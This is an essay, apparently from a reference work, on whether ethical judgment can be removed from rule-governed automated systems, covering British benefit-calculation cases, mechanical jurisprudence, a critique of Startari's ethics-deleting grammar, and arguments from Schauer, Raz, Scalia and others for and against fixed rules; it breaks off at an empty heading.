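# Can ethical judgment be removed from rule-governed automated systems?

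## What removing ethical judgment from a system could mean

In a rule-governed automated system, stated rules determine every output. Examples include software that calculates benefit payments and smart contracts, which are programs that move money on a shared digital ledger once certain conditions hold. Governments and firms adopt such systems because they are quick and cheap and treat like cases alike. Lawyers and philosophers were arguing about whether rule-governed systems need ethics long before computers existed. Some writers hold that a designer can remove ethical evaluation without loss. Others, drawing on Aristotle, Kant and later philosophers, hold that nobody can write or apply a rule well without practical judgment.

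Part of the disagreement is about what "removing" judgment would mean. In *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher John Tasioulas (2023) describes algorithms as procedures that need no judgment to carry out, because every step is settled in advance. He also holds that any regulation of AI, down to one person's choice about buying a social robot for an elderly mother, involves judgments about what makes life worth living and what people owe to others. These claims are compatible, because people can use ethical judgment in deciding what to do with a procedure whose steps require none.

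### Judgment, rules and outcomes

Ethical judgment means deciding what someone ought to do in a particular case, including whether a rule should apply to it. An ethical rule is a general statement, such as "do not take money from people who need it", which a person can write down and a machine can store. *Seven Elements of Phronesis* (Koutsikouri, Hylving and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the difference through the questions people ask when they judge: whether a result is reasonable, whether the categories are right, and what matters in the situation. (Phronesis is Aristotle's word for practical wisdom, the trained ability to see what a particular situation calls for.) An election clerk who checks birth dates against a voting age of 18 doesn't need to ask these questions, though whoever chose that age presumably asked them.

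A system can produce good outcomes without making ethical judgments. A thermostat can keep a frail tenant warm through the winter without weighing the tenant's health, and a tax table can produce a fair bill without weighing the taxpayer's circumstances. In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009), the philosopher James Moor calls anything whose actions have ethical consequences an "ethical impact agent", the weakest of his categories. His examples include a digital watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. He places a cash machine one level higher, as an "implicit ethical agent", because its designers built in safeguards such as a check on available funds.

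His most useful example is an imaginary program that compares dates using only the last two digits of the year. It does good before 2000, but afterward it does harm because it treats new dates as older than those of the late twentieth century. The code is the same in both periods, and the program exercises no judgment in either. So a run of good results is weak evidence that a system judges, and a bad result doesn't by itself show that judgment has been lost.

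Moor thinks that a machine could one day judge, at least in limited situations. His "explicit ethical agents" would work out what to do when principles conflict, and would act from ethics as well as in accordance with it. He answers the objection that machines lack consciousness by pointing to chess programs, which play well without it because they get the right information and process it well. Koutsikouri and colleagues disagree. They argue that judgment draws on emotion, sensory perception, experience and an awareness of what one does not know, while an automated decision system needs known data and goals that somebody has already set. Their paper is conceptual and reports no test of any system. Moor at least proposes a test, asking the machine for its justifications and comparing them with those of good human decision-makers. The definition of ethical judgment leaves the question open,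 as it should, because it specifies what judging is without specifying who or what can do it.

### Three senses of removal

Someone who claims to have taken ethical judgment out of a system could mean any of the following:

- Removal from the program: no step or symbol in the system represents an ethical consideration.
- Removal at application: nobody and nothing exercises ethical judgment at the point of deciding a case.
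- Removal altogether: no ethical judgment enters the design, use or review of the system.

Ethical judgment can be absent from a program but present when the program is applied, or the reverse. A program with no ethical content may pass its figures to a caseworker who thinks hard about each family. Another program may add ten points whenever a "hardship" field is ticked, and process a million files without anyone considering whether the points suit the person. Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics have the same weakness. The first law is clearly ethical, since it forbids a robot to let a human come to harm, but Moor points out that a robot assistant applying it thoroughly might obstruct its owner's plans because most plans carry some risk.

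Each sense also requires different evidence. Reading the code can show whether ethical considerations appear in the program. Finding out whether anyone exercises judgment when the rules are applied requires observing how cases are handled. The claim that judgment has been removed altogether requires evidence about the system's whole history. Much of the dispute conflates these senses. Startari (2025) argues in *Grammar Without Judgment* that a formal grammar can eliminate the "ethical trace" from its operations. This is a claim about the program, and even if the grammar eliminated that trace completely, it would remain an open question who chose the grammar and who checks its results.

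The worth of a system's outputs depends partly on their formal validity and legitimacy. An output is formally valid if the system produced it in the way its own rules require. An authority or decision is legitimate if it is rightful or, in the descriptive sense, if people believe it is rightful.

### An invented example: the late wages

A hypothetical benefit pays 400 a month. Under its rules, the agency recovers the payment for any month in which a claimant's income exceeds 1,000. One claimant earns 600 a month. Her employer's payroll breaks down in January and February, and in March she receives three months' wages together. The software records income of 0, 0 and 1,800, so it recovers the 400 for March. If her employer had paid on time, the software would have recorded 600 each month and recovered nothing.

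The recovery is formally valid. Is judgment missing?

Ethical judgment can be removed from the program. The code compares two numbers, and it has no variable for why the money arrived late or what the claimant will now live on. The figure of 1,000 probably expresses a view about how much is enough, but only in the minds of the people who picked it. The code would run the same way if they had chosen the number at random.

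Whether judgment is present when the rule is applied depends on facts that the example has so far left out. Judgment is missing if the software takes the money back before anyone looks. It is present if an officer with the power to waive the debt reads the file first, even if she decides to enforce. The case is less clear if an officer must approve every recovery and approves hundreds a day unread. A human name on a decision is poor evidence that a human judged the case. Koutsikouri and colleagues note that some organisations use people to "rubber stamp" automated decisions specifically to escape the regulations on fully automated ones.

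Some judgment remains in the system. Its designers chose the month rather than the year as the unit, and the date of receipt rather than the date of the work. They also chose to recover the whole 400, and whether an officer would review the recovery. But they may have made these choices for convenience, without considering fairness, and there is a real case in which this happened.

### Two real benefits

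The facts of the Court of Appeal case *Secretary of State for Work And Pensions v Johnson & Ors* (2020) closely resemble the invented ones. Danielle Johnson worked in a school canteen for £472 a month and claimed universal credit, the main British benefit for people on low incomes. Her employer paid her on the last working day of the month, and her monthly assessment period began on the last day of the month. Whenever that day fell on a weekend or bank holiday, her wages came early. The software then counted two wages in one period and, often, none in another. Meers, in *Fatally upsetting the computer*, attributes this to the design of the computer system. The effects on her benefit did not even out, because claimants with children may earn a certain amount before their benefit starts to fall, and that allowance went unused in a period with no recorded wages. In 2018 a claimant with Johnson's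 pay pattern would have lost it four times.

The government defended applying the regulation without judgment. Its lawyers argued that millions of monthly awards depended on an automatic calculation, and that officials could not carry out an "evaluative exercise" to work out which wages belonged to which period. Correcting a single award by hand would take about an hour and a half, and rebuilding the calculator would cost at least £7.35 million. Hall's *UC and 'double payment' of wages* explains that the Court of Appeal departed from the High Court's reading of the regulation. The government therefore won on the wording, and the awards were formally valid. But all three judges held that the failure to provide for the problem, which may have affected 85,000 claimants, was irrational and therefore unlawful.

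Lady Justice Rose found nothing in the papers to show that anyone had raised this problem with the minister while the benefit was being designed. The sceptic may therefore be right about the designers, and judgment came in later, through the court's review. She also thought that the software could be made to handle most cases by recognising when a pay date coincides with the end of a period and moving the second of two roughly equal payments. This called for better judgment in design but did not require an official to consider every claimant. The judges accepted that a workable scheme needs bright-line rules that will be hard on some people. The government laid new regulations in October 2020 that let it reallocate a wage payment to a different period, according to a ministerial answer on the website Parallel Parliament.

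Carer's Allowance, a weekly British benefit for people who look after someone with a disability, is all-or-nothing, like the invented rule. A carer who earns a penny over the weekly limit loses the whole week's payment. In *Independent Review of Carer's Allowance Overpayments*, Sayce (2025) heard from carers whose clients had paid invoices late and from others who had received back pay in a lump sum. One health worker had to repay about £300 of allowance because of a £200 bonus received during the Covid pandemic. Between 2019 and 2024, the department detected an earnings-related overpayment for one in five carers who combined the allowance with a job.

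Here the law did let officials use judgment when they applied it. They could average a carer's earnings over five weeks or some other period, which a 2003 appeal decision described as "more a matter of judgment than of science". In 2020 the department issued internal guidance so restrictive that some staff told Sayce they had never had a case they could average, and others said averaging happened "once in a blue moon". The guidance removed most of the judgment, even though the regulations had not changed and human officials still made the decisions. The UK government is now reassessing cases from April 2015 to September 2025 because its guidance did not accurately reflect the law on averaging.

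Giving officials more discretion might not have been enough to help carers. Sayce also found that open-ended discretion had left carers unable to predict how the department would treat their earnings, and she recommended regulations that set out more clearly what officials must do. The latest reform goes further towards clear rules. Lanyon reports in *End to Carer's Allowance cliff edge announced in Autumn Budget 2026* that from 2030–31 carers in England and Wales will lose £1 of allowance for each £1 they earn above the limit. Officials can apply this taper without making a judgment, and a mistimed payslip will cost carers much less.

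### Mechanical jurisprudence

The wish to apply law mechanically is much older than software. In the nineteenth century some jurists, now usually called formalists, treated law as a set of fixed concepts from which a judge could deduce the answer to any case. The American jurist Roscoe Pound (1908) named and criticized this practice in *Mechanical Jurisprudence*. He took its motives seriously. People want like cases treated alike and want to know in advance where they stand, and a reasoned body of law limits corruption, ignorance and the judge's personal leanings. But Pound saw such law as a means, and held that law "must be judged by the results it achieves".

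Pound's examples show what happens when lawyers forget that. Suppose A telegraphs B to buy shares, but the telegram arrives reading "sell". The German jurist Savigny deduced from the concept of a contract that no contract existed and that A owed B nothing. Courts followed this reasoning until the results proved too unjust to keep. The late Roman "law of citations" went further. It named the past jurists whom lawyers could cite and gave all but one of them equal authority, so judges settled disputed questions of law by counting the jurists on each side. This almost completely removed ethical judgment from the application of the law, though someone first had to choose the jurists. Pound also cites Aristotle, whose account of equity (the correction of a general rule in a case its maker did not foresee) later critics of rigid rules rely on, as a defender of an all-or-nothing rule. Under that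 rule, a plaintiff who claimed twenty minae but proved a debt of eighteen got nothing, and Aristotle opposed a reform that would have let the jurors award the eighteen.

Dean notes in the encyclopedia entry *Mechanical Jurisprudence* that critics used Pound's phrase, along with jibes about "slot machine" theories of law, to caricature their opponents. The phrase is better evidence of what the critics feared than of what formalist judges believed they were doing.

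Pound wanted principles that judges could apply intelligently to the facts at hand, but he did not want judges to follow their sympathies. He complained of "flabby equitable application of law" in the American courts, and of judges who decided on the result they wanted and then searched the books for cases to support it. He looked to legislatures to supply the principles because they could hold hearings and study the conditions in which a law would operate in a way that no court could.

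## The formal argument that a grammar can delete ethical judgment

The mechanical jurisprudence that Pound criticized still needed a judge to carry out the deductions. In *Grammar Without Judgment*, the linguist Agustin Startari describes a system that works without a person. It rewrites symbols according to fixed rules until it reaches an output, and those rules can delete a symbol that stands for ethical judgment along the way. He concludes that judgment is optional in such a system. The argument is short, and a reader can check most of it by hand.

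Startari relies on three terms. A compiled rule (*regla compilada*) is a rule that a machine can run directly, with nobody interpreting it. The executable sovereign (*soberano ejecutable*) is his name for the authority that such rules have simply because they run. His *Executable Power Is Not a Metaphor. It's Code* introduces both terms, with smart contracts and language models among its examples. The ethical trace is the mark that moral deliberation leaves in the process that generates an output. In the formal argument, the compiled rule becomes a rewriting rule and the ethical trace becomes a single symbol, but the executable sovereign is not used in any derivation.

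Startari deposited the paper on Zenodo, an open repository, on 1 July 2025, and it appeared on the preprint site SSRN ten days later. Zenodo labels it a journal article, and a note in the paper describes it as peer-reviewed, but neither repository names a journal. According to the same note, the paper is part of a book, released early with the permission of the book's publisher, LeFortune.

### Grammars and derivations

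A formal grammar is a recipe for building strings of symbols. Startari uses the standard definition, in which a grammar G = (N, Σ, P, S) has four parts:

- Σ is the set of terminal symbols, the only ones that may appear in a finished string.
- N is the set of non-terminal symbols, which serve as working material while the string is under construction.
- P is the set of productions, or rewriting rules. A production α → β permits the replacement of α with β.
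- S is the non-terminal symbol from which every string starts.

A derivation is the sequence of replacements that leads from S to a string. A toy grammar of English might have the productions S → NP VP, NP → *the clerk* and VP → *waits*, where NP stands for noun phrase and VP for verb phrase. One derivation is S ⇒ NP VP ⇒ *the clerk* VP ⇒ *the clerk waits*. It ends there because only terminal symbols remain.

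The linguist Noam Chomsky sorted formal grammars into four types by the form their productions may take. Type-0, or unrestricted, grammars are the most permissive. The left side of a production can be any nonempty string, and the right side can be any string, including the empty one. For every set of strings that a Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer with unlimited memory) can list, there is a type-0 grammar that generates it.

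### The deletion rule

Startari adds a non-terminal symbol, [E], to this standard apparatus to represent the ethical trace. [E] shows that a moral condition has come up in the derivation, but not what the condition is.

An insertion rule of the form α → γ[E]δ introduces the symbol [E] by replacing a string α with one that contains [E]. A grammar need not have such a rule, and without one [E] never appears. Where [E] does appear, the deletion rule [E] → ∅ removes it. In the derivation S ⇒ α ⇒ γ[E]δ ⇒ γδ ⇒ … ⇒ ω, where ω is the finished string, [E] is inserted at the second step and deleted at the third, and nothing in ω corresponds to it.

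The deletion must happen within four steps of the insertion, which Startari writes as k ≤ 4. In *AI Syntactic Power and Legitimacy* (2026), a book with a revised version of the argument, he explains that [E] must be deleted before interpretation begins. Otherwise an output might seem to rest on a judgment that the system had since erased. This justifies having a limit, but not setting it at four. In the 2025 paper, he describes the number as empirically defined and cites his own earlier work. The productions he lists cannot count steps, so the limit is a condition added to the grammar.

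Startari then argues that the system has lost nothing it needs. The deletion rule is a production like any other, the derivation still ends in a valid string, and the grammar is still Turing-complete "by definition", or able to carry out any computation. He concludes that judgment may be "structurally optional, syntactically erasable, and operationally unnecessary".

The claim about Turing-completeness is true of Type-0 grammars as a class, but a single Type-0 grammar can be very weak. The toy grammar of English is Type-0 and generates exactly one sentence. Whether a particular grammar is Turing-complete after it loses [E] depends on its other productions. Even Turing-completeness wouldn't settle much, since a Turing-complete system can calculate an unfair benefit award as easily as a fair one.

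An annex reports that in a test corpus of n = 1,000 derivations, a proportion p = 0.94 lost [E] within the limit, with a standard error of about 0.0075, calculated as √(p(1 − p)/n). Startari takes this low standard error as a sign that the deletion rule is highly reliable. But he doesn't describe the corpus, list the productions behind it or explain how he chose the derivations, and his heading, "Sample Application", suggests that the numbers may only illustrate the formula. Even if the corpus were real, the standard error wouldn't support his reading, because it measures how precisely a sample estimates a proportion, not how large the proportion is. It would still have been 0.0075 if the rule had worked in only 6% of the derivations.

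### What follows from the definition

Startari makes [E] a non-terminal symbol and specifies that it is "not terminally productive", so it never turns into anything that could appear in a finished string. Finished strings contain only terminal symbols, so none of them contains [E], whatever it stands for. The same derivation would show that a grammar can delete arithmetic if he had labelled the symbol "arithmetic", so the disappearance of [E] isn't a discovery about ethics.

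Non-terminal symbols always disappear from the finished string. The sentence *the clerk waits* doesn't contain the symbol NP, but this doesn't show that English can do without noun phrases, because NP determined what kind of words could go in that position before it was replaced. So the important question is whether a symbol affects the string before it disappears.

Startari defines [E] as unproductive, which comes close to ruling out any effect. In a footnote, however, he allows it a role in "potential conditional branching", which would mean that [E] could change how a derivation proceeds. This is the case that matters for his thesis, because a consideration that could never alter a decision is a poor model of ethical judgment.

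### Two grammars for a benefit claim

A pair of very small grammars can show the difference, using the decision about the late wages, in which an agency either recovers a payment or waives the debt. Call the first the idle grammar, because [E] has no influence in it:

- S → claim [E] D
- D → recover
- [E] → ∅

Here D is a non-terminal symbol for the decision still to come, while "claim" and "recover" are terminal symbols. A derivation runs S ⇒ claim [E] D ⇒ claim D ⇒ claim recover. This is the grammar's only output, and it would be the same if the first production were simply S → claim D, so adding [E] and then deleting it has no effect on the output. The grammar as written still needs the deletion rule, because without it every derivation would stall at "claim [E] recover", which contains a non-terminal symbol. The argument would also correctly describe a benefit program with a "fairness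 considered" field that no later step reads.

In the waiver grammar, [E] makes a difference:

- S → claim [E] D
- [E] D → waive
- [E] D → recover
- D → recover

The grammar has two outputs, "claim waive" and "claim recover". It can produce "claim waive" only while [E] is next to D. One can read this as an agency that may waive or recover if it has considered the claimant's circumstances, and can only recover if it hasn't.

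Adding [E] → ∅ as an ordinary production leaves both recovery and a waiver derivable. It adds a new derivation of recovery, through "claim D", but doesn't block the derivation of a waiver. The same holds for any grammar, because a production permits a rewrite without requiring it, so a new production can add outputs but can't remove any. As an ordinary member of P, the deletion rule therefore lets the system bypass judgment, but doesn't remove judgment from a grammar in which judgment matters.

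If the rule is instead obligatory, every derivation must apply it to any [E] that appears, and "claim recover" is the only output left.

| Grammar | Deletion rule | Possible outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Idle | Optional | claim recover |
| Waiver | Absent | claim waive; claim recover |
| Waiver | Optional | claim waive; claim recover |
| Waiver | Obligatory | claim recover |

Startari uses both versions. In the body of the paper, deletion "may" follow the insertion of [E], while in the annex the system "must" erase it in time. Only the obligatory version removes judgment from the waiver grammar, by removing an outcome. An agency that adopted it would in effect be deciding that no claimant's circumstances justify a waiver, which is a substantive ethical decision. The internal guidance on Carer's Allowance came close to removing averaging in the same way.

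The optional rule leaves a further gap, because both outputs are valid and the productions don't determine which one a particular claimant will get. Somebody has to choose, or the designer has to add a rule for choosing, such as always trying the first production on the list.

Startari's own examples often resemble the waiver grammar. He imagines a smart contract with the clause "penalize only malicious actors" and points out that the system would treat malice as a mere variable. He is right that the penalty would still go ahead if the deletion rule erased that variable, but the contract would then also penalize people who had made honest mistakes. He also draws a comparison with compilers, the programs that translate source code into a form a machine can run, and notes that they remove debug symbols and fail-safes from finished software. Debug symbols help programmers trace faults, and removing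 them normally leaves a program's results unchanged, as in the idle grammar, but removing a fail-safe changes what happens when something goes wrong.

Startari also claims that no external tool could detect the deletion, because [E] leaves no trace in the output. This is plausible if an auditor sees only one decision. But an auditor who could read the grammar's rules would find the deletion rule, and one who could compare several thousand decisions might notice that the agency had never waived a debt.

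### Derivability as a test

Startari counts an output as legitimate if the grammar's productions derive it. Even if formal validity can confer legitimacy, this test has a technical problem. Whether a Type-0 grammar derives a given string is undecidable, meaning that no general procedure can answer the question for every grammar and every string. These grammars can simulate any computer program, so a procedure that settled every question about derivability would also settle whether any given program eventually stops. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can do that.

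The difficulty affects only one side of a dispute. A search through all derivations, shortest first, will eventually find one if the string is derivable, but may never end if it isn't. Anyone can check a derivation step by step, so an agency that has one can prove that its decision is valid. A claimant who believes that the rules don't support the decision has no method that is sure to establish this. A procedural rule could require the agency to produce its derivation every time, but legitimacy would then depend partly on that rule about who has to prove what, not on derivability alone.

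In one passage, Startari writes that legitimate execution finishes within "bounded derivational windows" of at most four steps. If this limit applies to the whole derivation, it would solve the problem, because a finite list of productions allows only finitely many derivations of that length and anyone could check them all. But the grammar could then generate only finitely many strings and would not be Turing-complete. If the limit applies only to the deletion of [E], the rest of the derivation can be any length, and the problem remains.

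Most benefit rules don't have this undecidability problem, because they are far simpler than an unrestricted grammar. For example, a program that compares a month's income with 1,000 always finishes. The undecidability comes from modeling authority with the most powerful class of grammars, which these systems rarely need.

### Later versions and sources

In the 2026 book, Startari presents the argument as a departure from Aristotle's practical wisdom and Kant's categorical imperative, the principle that people should act only on rules they could will everyone to follow. He states his position more strongly there, writing that "what is derivable is executable, and what is executable is legitimate". In an annex, he redefines the ethical symbol E as a set of terminal symbols, such as markers of fairness, consent and accountability. This could have made the thesis more substantial, because deleting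 a terminal symbol changes the finished text, for example from "recover with consent" to "recover". But he allows deletion only where the derivation can still reach a valid output, and then argues in a circle by treating those valid outputs as proof that E was never necessary.

In a third definition, from Startari's blog post on legal drafting, *How Legal Language Loses Responsibility When It Becomes Executable*, the ethical trace is any sign in a text of who is responsible for a decision, why they made it and on what grounds. On this definition, "The agency requires…" has a trace that "It is required that…" lacks. Startari considers this loss legally dangerous, because a clause that names no accountable actor breaks the chain of liability, and he urges drafters to name the actor. His advice is sensible, but such a trace is poor evidence of judgment, because an official can deliberate for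 a week and then write "It is required", or sign "The agency requires" without reading the file.

The later *My AI, My Regime* (Startari, 2025) applies the compiled rule to the rules that users set for an AI system. The 2026 book also adds two chapters of proposed measurements. One design would run 1,000 institutional prompts under five versions of a model's standing instructions, to see whether the wording changes who holds the power to decide. Startari has published the protocols but reports no results. A positive result wouldn't confirm the deletion thesis, because his map of the book lists that thesis as an assumption behind both chapters. Startari invited readers to debate the hypothesis in *What happens when a syntactic rule is powerful enough to erase ethics*, but no published reply has turned up.

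His account of the opposing literature is difficult to check. The paper argues against two books, Thomas Anderson's *Modal Logics of Obligation and Permission* (Cambridge University Press, 2024) and the philosopher Luciano Floridi's *Ethics, Algorithms, and Alignment* (Oxford University Press, 2023). The library catalogues of Texas A&M and Heidelberg universities do list a 2023 Oxford book by Floridi, but its title is *The ethics of artificial intelligence*. Neither book has been confirmed to exist under the title given in the paper. The 2026 book still cites both in the chapter on judgment but omits them from its reference list, despite an editorial promise that readers can follow any citation to its source. The formal argument doesn't depend on these works, but the claim to have found something that earlier writers overlooked does.

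### A system without ethical symbols

Despite these objections, the thesis is right that a system can run to completion without representing ethics, though it doesn't need a deletion rule to do so. Startari cites SHRDLU, Terry Winograd's program from the early 1970s, which followed typed commands about a simulated world of blocks and worked without any moral variables. Removing ethical judgment from a program in this sense is common.

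In a summary of his paper, Startari writes that choosing to use a grammar that erases judgment "is not neutral". The grammar has no production rule for making that choice.

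## The case for replacing judgment with fixed rules

While Startari asks what a grammar can run without, lawyers and social scientists have argued on more practical grounds for keeping ethical judgment out of individual decisions, because officials who exercise it often make those decisions worse. This is an argument for removing judgment when rules are applied. Its defenders admit that fixed rules lead to mistakes, but they expect case-by-case judgment to lead to more, or to do other kinds of damage.

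### Administration "without regard for persons"

In his early twentieth-century work *Bureaucracy*, the German sociologist Max Weber likened a fully developed bureaucracy to machine production and other forms of administration to production by hand. Its officials handle business by calculable rules and "without regard for persons". Weber wrote that a bureaucracy develops more perfectly the more it is "dehumanized", meaning that love, hatred and other incalculable feelings are removed from official work. He was contrasting it with earlier administration, in which a lord moved by sympathy or gratitude decided what people received. People who demand equality before the law and protection from arbitrary power are asking for officials who ignore such feelings.

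Weber was describing this kind of administration more than recommending it. He noted that bureaucracy can hinder officials from handling a case as its particular features require, and that formal equality does little for people without property. He also left more room for judgment than "dehumanized" suggests. He thought that every bureaucratic act has a reason behind it that people could debate, and that this reason may be a weighing of ends and means instead of a rule. An official who averages a carer's earnings after considering the purpose of averaging could meet this standard, while one who does it because she likes the carer could not. Weber's account therefore supports removing favoritism, but a further argument is needed for removing ethical judgment as well.

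### When a faulty rule beats a skilled official

The American legal scholar Frederick Schauer defined a rule in *Playing by the Rules* (1991) as a generalization that people follow even where it fails to serve its purpose, and restated this view the same year in *Rules and the Rule of Law*. A minimum driving age of sixteen is meant to ensure that drivers are responsible, but some fifteen-year-olds would drive well and some adults drive badly. An official who makes an exception whenever that aim seems to call for one is using the age limit as a rule of thumb. Treating it as a rule means refusing such exceptions, and so sometimes knowingly reaching the wrong result.

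Schauer thinks this can be worth it because officials also misjudge when to make exceptions. He imagines a police officer who wants to conduct electronic surveillance without the required court order because she is convinced that the suspect is dangerous. She may be right, but a policy of letting officers skip the order whenever they are convinced would also cover those who are wrong. Schauer asks whether it could be immoral to prefer a procedure that makes six mistakes in a thousand to one that makes ten. He argues that rejecting a rule because of one bad result is like seeing a double six on the first throw and concluding that twelve is a more likely total than seven.

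An invented benefit agency shows how the comparison works. The agency decides 1,000 cases by a fixed rule, which gives the wrong answer in 50. It then lets its officials depart from the rule. They correct 40 of the 50 mistakes, but they also spoil a share x of the 950 cases that the rule had got right. The total number of errors is now:

10 + 950x

Suppose a rule gets 50 of 1,000 decisions wrong, and officials with discretion would fix 40 of those mistakes but spoil a fraction x of the 950 correct decisions. The total number of errors would then be 10 + 950x, which is lower than 50 only if x is below 40/950, or about 4.2%. If the officials spoil 8% of the correct decisions, the total is 86, and the agency would have done better to keep the rule. If they spoil 3%, the total is about 39, and discretion produces fewer errors than the rule. Officials who fix four-fifths of a rule's mistakes can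 still add more errors than they remove, because for every mistake there are 19 correct decisions that they might spoil.

The threshold depends on how often the rule errs. If it errs in 200 cases and the officials again correct four-fifths of them, they can get up to 20% of the remaining cases wrong before discretion becomes worse than the rule. If the rule errs in only 10 cases, the limit is about 0.8%.

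A simple count also treats all errors as equally serious, whereas Schauer multiplies the frequency of errors by the harm they do. Suppose each of the rule's errors leaves a family in debt and does three times as much harm as an official's mistaken departure from the rule. Relying on officials who spoil 8% of the good decisions then causes less harm than applying the rule, 106 units against 150.

So the argument depends heavily on x, which is hard to measure because somebody has to decide which decisions the officials spoiled. Schauer doesn't claim to know x, but he argues that nobody should assume it is low for all officials in all settings. He also stresses that rules aren't always good to have.

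The agency might do better than either option by letting officials depart from the rule only in selected cases. Suppose it can pick out 100 cases that contain 40 of the rule's 50 mistakes. If officials still correct four-fifths of the mistakes they see and spoil 8% of the good decisions, the total falls to about 23 errors. Lady Justice Rose's suggested fix for the universal credit software would select cases in this way. Schauer thinks American judges already do something similar, following the rule unless a "peek" at the wider circumstances reveals a strong reason against it.

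### Ethical reasons for excluding judgment

Schauer argues that whoever designs a decision process has a moral responsibility to minimize moral mistakes, and that meeting it may mean stopping officials from acting on their own views. This argument relies on ethical judgment, which a critic might call self-defeating, but Schauer doesn't want to remove judgment altogether. He grants, for the sake of argument, that an official should always do what she thinks best, yet holds that the designer may still be right to prevent her, because the designer is considering what many officials will do in many cases. He calls this the "asymmetry of authority". *Second-Order Decisions* classes adopting firm rules as a "High-Low" strategy, in which people do the hard thinking beforehand so that later decisions are easy. On that account, no strategy is best in the abstract, so choosing this one also calls for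 judgment.

In *Practical Reason and Norms*, the legal philosopher Joseph Raz (1999) argues that a rule gives an official a reason to act and an "exclusionary reason", which is a reason not to act on some of the considerations against it. In the example of the late wages, the rule gives an officer a reason to recover the 400 and a reason not to act on her opinion that the income limit is too low. The rule excludes her opinion from this decision without outweighing it. Her opinion may be correct, and she can still tell her manager that the limit is unjust.

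Startari's deletion rule erases the ethical symbol whatever it stands for. Raz's exclusion is more selective and needs a justification. Schauer, drawing on Raz, justifies it on the grounds that somebody else may be better at working out what ought to happen, or that the question may lie outside the official's authority. Exclusion also leaves some reasons in force. As Heuer (2023) notes in *The Point of Exclusionary Reasons*, a person who has promised to meet a friend for lunch may break the promise if an elderly relative urgently needs help. Someone therefore has to decide which considerations a benefit rule excludes and which can still defeat it. If the designers get this right in advance, software can apply the rule.

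Software also removes the need to deter officials from disobeying rules. A human official can always look beyond the rule to the facts of the case, and Schauer doubted that most societies would punish an official whose disobedience had turned out well. He suggested punishing disobedience only when it turned out badly, but then very severely. No such threat is needed for a program that compares income with 1,000, because it has no access to the claimant's other circumstances. This also rules out the "peek" that lets a judge catch an outrageous result, so full automation removes more judgment than American law does as Schauer describes it.

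### Equal treatment and predictability

Counting errors leaves out some of the value of rules. In *The Rule of Law as a Law of Rules*, the US Supreme Court justice Antonin Scalia (1989) accepted that every rule fits a few cases badly, but he thought that people care about equal treatment at least as much as perfect answers. He wrote that children will accept a ban on television, but not a sibling being allowed to watch when they are not. Like the formalists, he wanted law to be predictable, and he recalled that Nero was said to have posted his edicts high on columns, where they were harder to read and so easier to break.

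Scalia also argues that general rules constrain the judges who announce them. A judge must follow her own rule in a later case even if she dislikes the result. The rule can also give her the courage to make an unpopular decision. It is easier to free a widely hated prisoner by citing a settled rule about police line-ups than by saying that, on balance, the trial may have been unfair.

These considerations could favor fixed rules even where discretion would produce slightly fewer errors. However, the argument from equal treatment depends on how good the rule's categories are. The universal credit software applied one formula to everybody, yet Danielle Johnson lost money only because of when her payday fell. Scalia also left some room for personal judgment. He quoted Aristotle's view that it should govern where lawmakers cannot frame an exact rule, although Aristotle's account of equity supports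 the opposing case. Schauer disagrees with Scalia about how far judges should go, and thinks a society might sensibly let them revise rules to avoid results that people would find intolerable.

### Where the law is settled enough to compute

Even a good argument for fixed rules is of little use to a software designer if the law doesn't settle the answer. In *The Variable Determinacy Thesis*, Surden (2011) argues that the law settles answers more fully in some areas than in others. Programs such as TurboTax calculate what US taxpayers owe from the figures they enter, and the tax authority routinely accepts the results. But Surden finds it hard to imagine a computer satisfactorily resolving most disputes about free speech.

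According to Surden, legal outcomes are determinate when officials have few choices to make. Officials may be able to choose which laws govern a case, what a word means or whether to create an exception, and each choice makes the result harder to foresee. Clear wording and official restraint both help. Tax software works partly because tax officials don't keep challenging people who relied on the published rules, though in principle they could. Surden concedes that areas of law with determinate outcomes are probably a small share of the whole and tend to be mundane, though there are still a fair number of them.

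His thesis identifies where software can reproduce the decisions officials would make, but not whether those decisions are good. The universal credit calculation was highly determinate even when it miscounted Johnson's wages. Officials can also make an area determinate by ruling out choices the law gives them, as largely happened with Carer's Allowance.

### Replacing the judge

Some recent writers would extend automation well beyond tax returns. In a 2019 draft of *Chief Justice Robots*, the law professor Eugene Volokh imagines a program that can write judicial opinions and proposes to assess it by its results. A panel of experts would compare its opinions with those of, say, ten average judges, without knowing which ones the program wrote. If it persuaded the panel at least as often as the average judge did, it would be good enough for the job, regardless of how it worked. He calls this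 the Modified John Henry Test, after the legendary railroad worker who raced a steam drill.

To the objection that machines lack compassion, Volokh replies that people need compassionate judgments more than compassionate judges, and that the panel could score opinions for compassion too. He also expects bias to be easier to find in a program. Testers could give it the same case twice, changing only a witness's race, and have it forget the first version in between. Nobody can do that reliably with a human judge. (Researchers have since measured how consistently language models decide cases.)

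This is a strong argument for replacing some human judges but a poor one for fixed rules, because Volokh's program would have to apply vague standards and identify cases that call for mercy. Moor might say that such a program exercises ethical judgment. If it doesn't, the members of the panel still do when they decide which opinions are compassionate. The program also might not offer the openness that Scalia wanted from rules, because Volokh accepts that its written reasons may not be the ones that produced its decision, which he thinks is often true of people too.

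Abdi Aidid and Benjamin Alarie's book *The Legal Singularity* (2023) makes a more ambitious argument, which Markou (2026), a critic, reconstructs in *Engineered Autopoiesis*. Aidid and Alarie argue that legal uncertainty causes injustice, because advice is expensive and powerful people exploit unclear law, and so eliminating uncertainty would make law fairer. As evidence that this is possible, they report models that predict outcomes under one US tax doctrine with over 90% accuracy. The end point would be "functional completeness", in which practically any legal question has an immediate and just answer. Critics say that computers miss something essential in legal reasoning. Aidid and Alarie reply that human courts make predictable mistakes, particularly in cases involving women and people of color.

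Computing power might weaken the case for simple rules. Law & Liberty's *Rules, Standards, and the Era of Computation* gives the example of Montana, which replaced a numerical speed limit with a duty to drive at a reasonable speed. The state's supreme court struck the law down because drivers couldn't tell what it required. An app that predicted the reasonable speed from the weather, the road and the time of day would give them notice without a fixed number. If that worked, one of Scalia's main reasons for preferring rules would be much weaker.

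Markou objects that the legal singularity would move discretion rather than eliminate it. People would still choose the training data, the features a model uses, the thresholds and the treatment of exceptions. A follower of Schauer could accept this, since the aim was to move judgment from officials to designers. Markou's objection about access is harder to answer. Courts are expensive and slow, but most people have even less chance of influencing a government's negotiations with a software supplier. He also doubts that a model's success in predicting decisions from past cases shows that it can extend the law to new kinds of facts.

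### How much removal a defender needs

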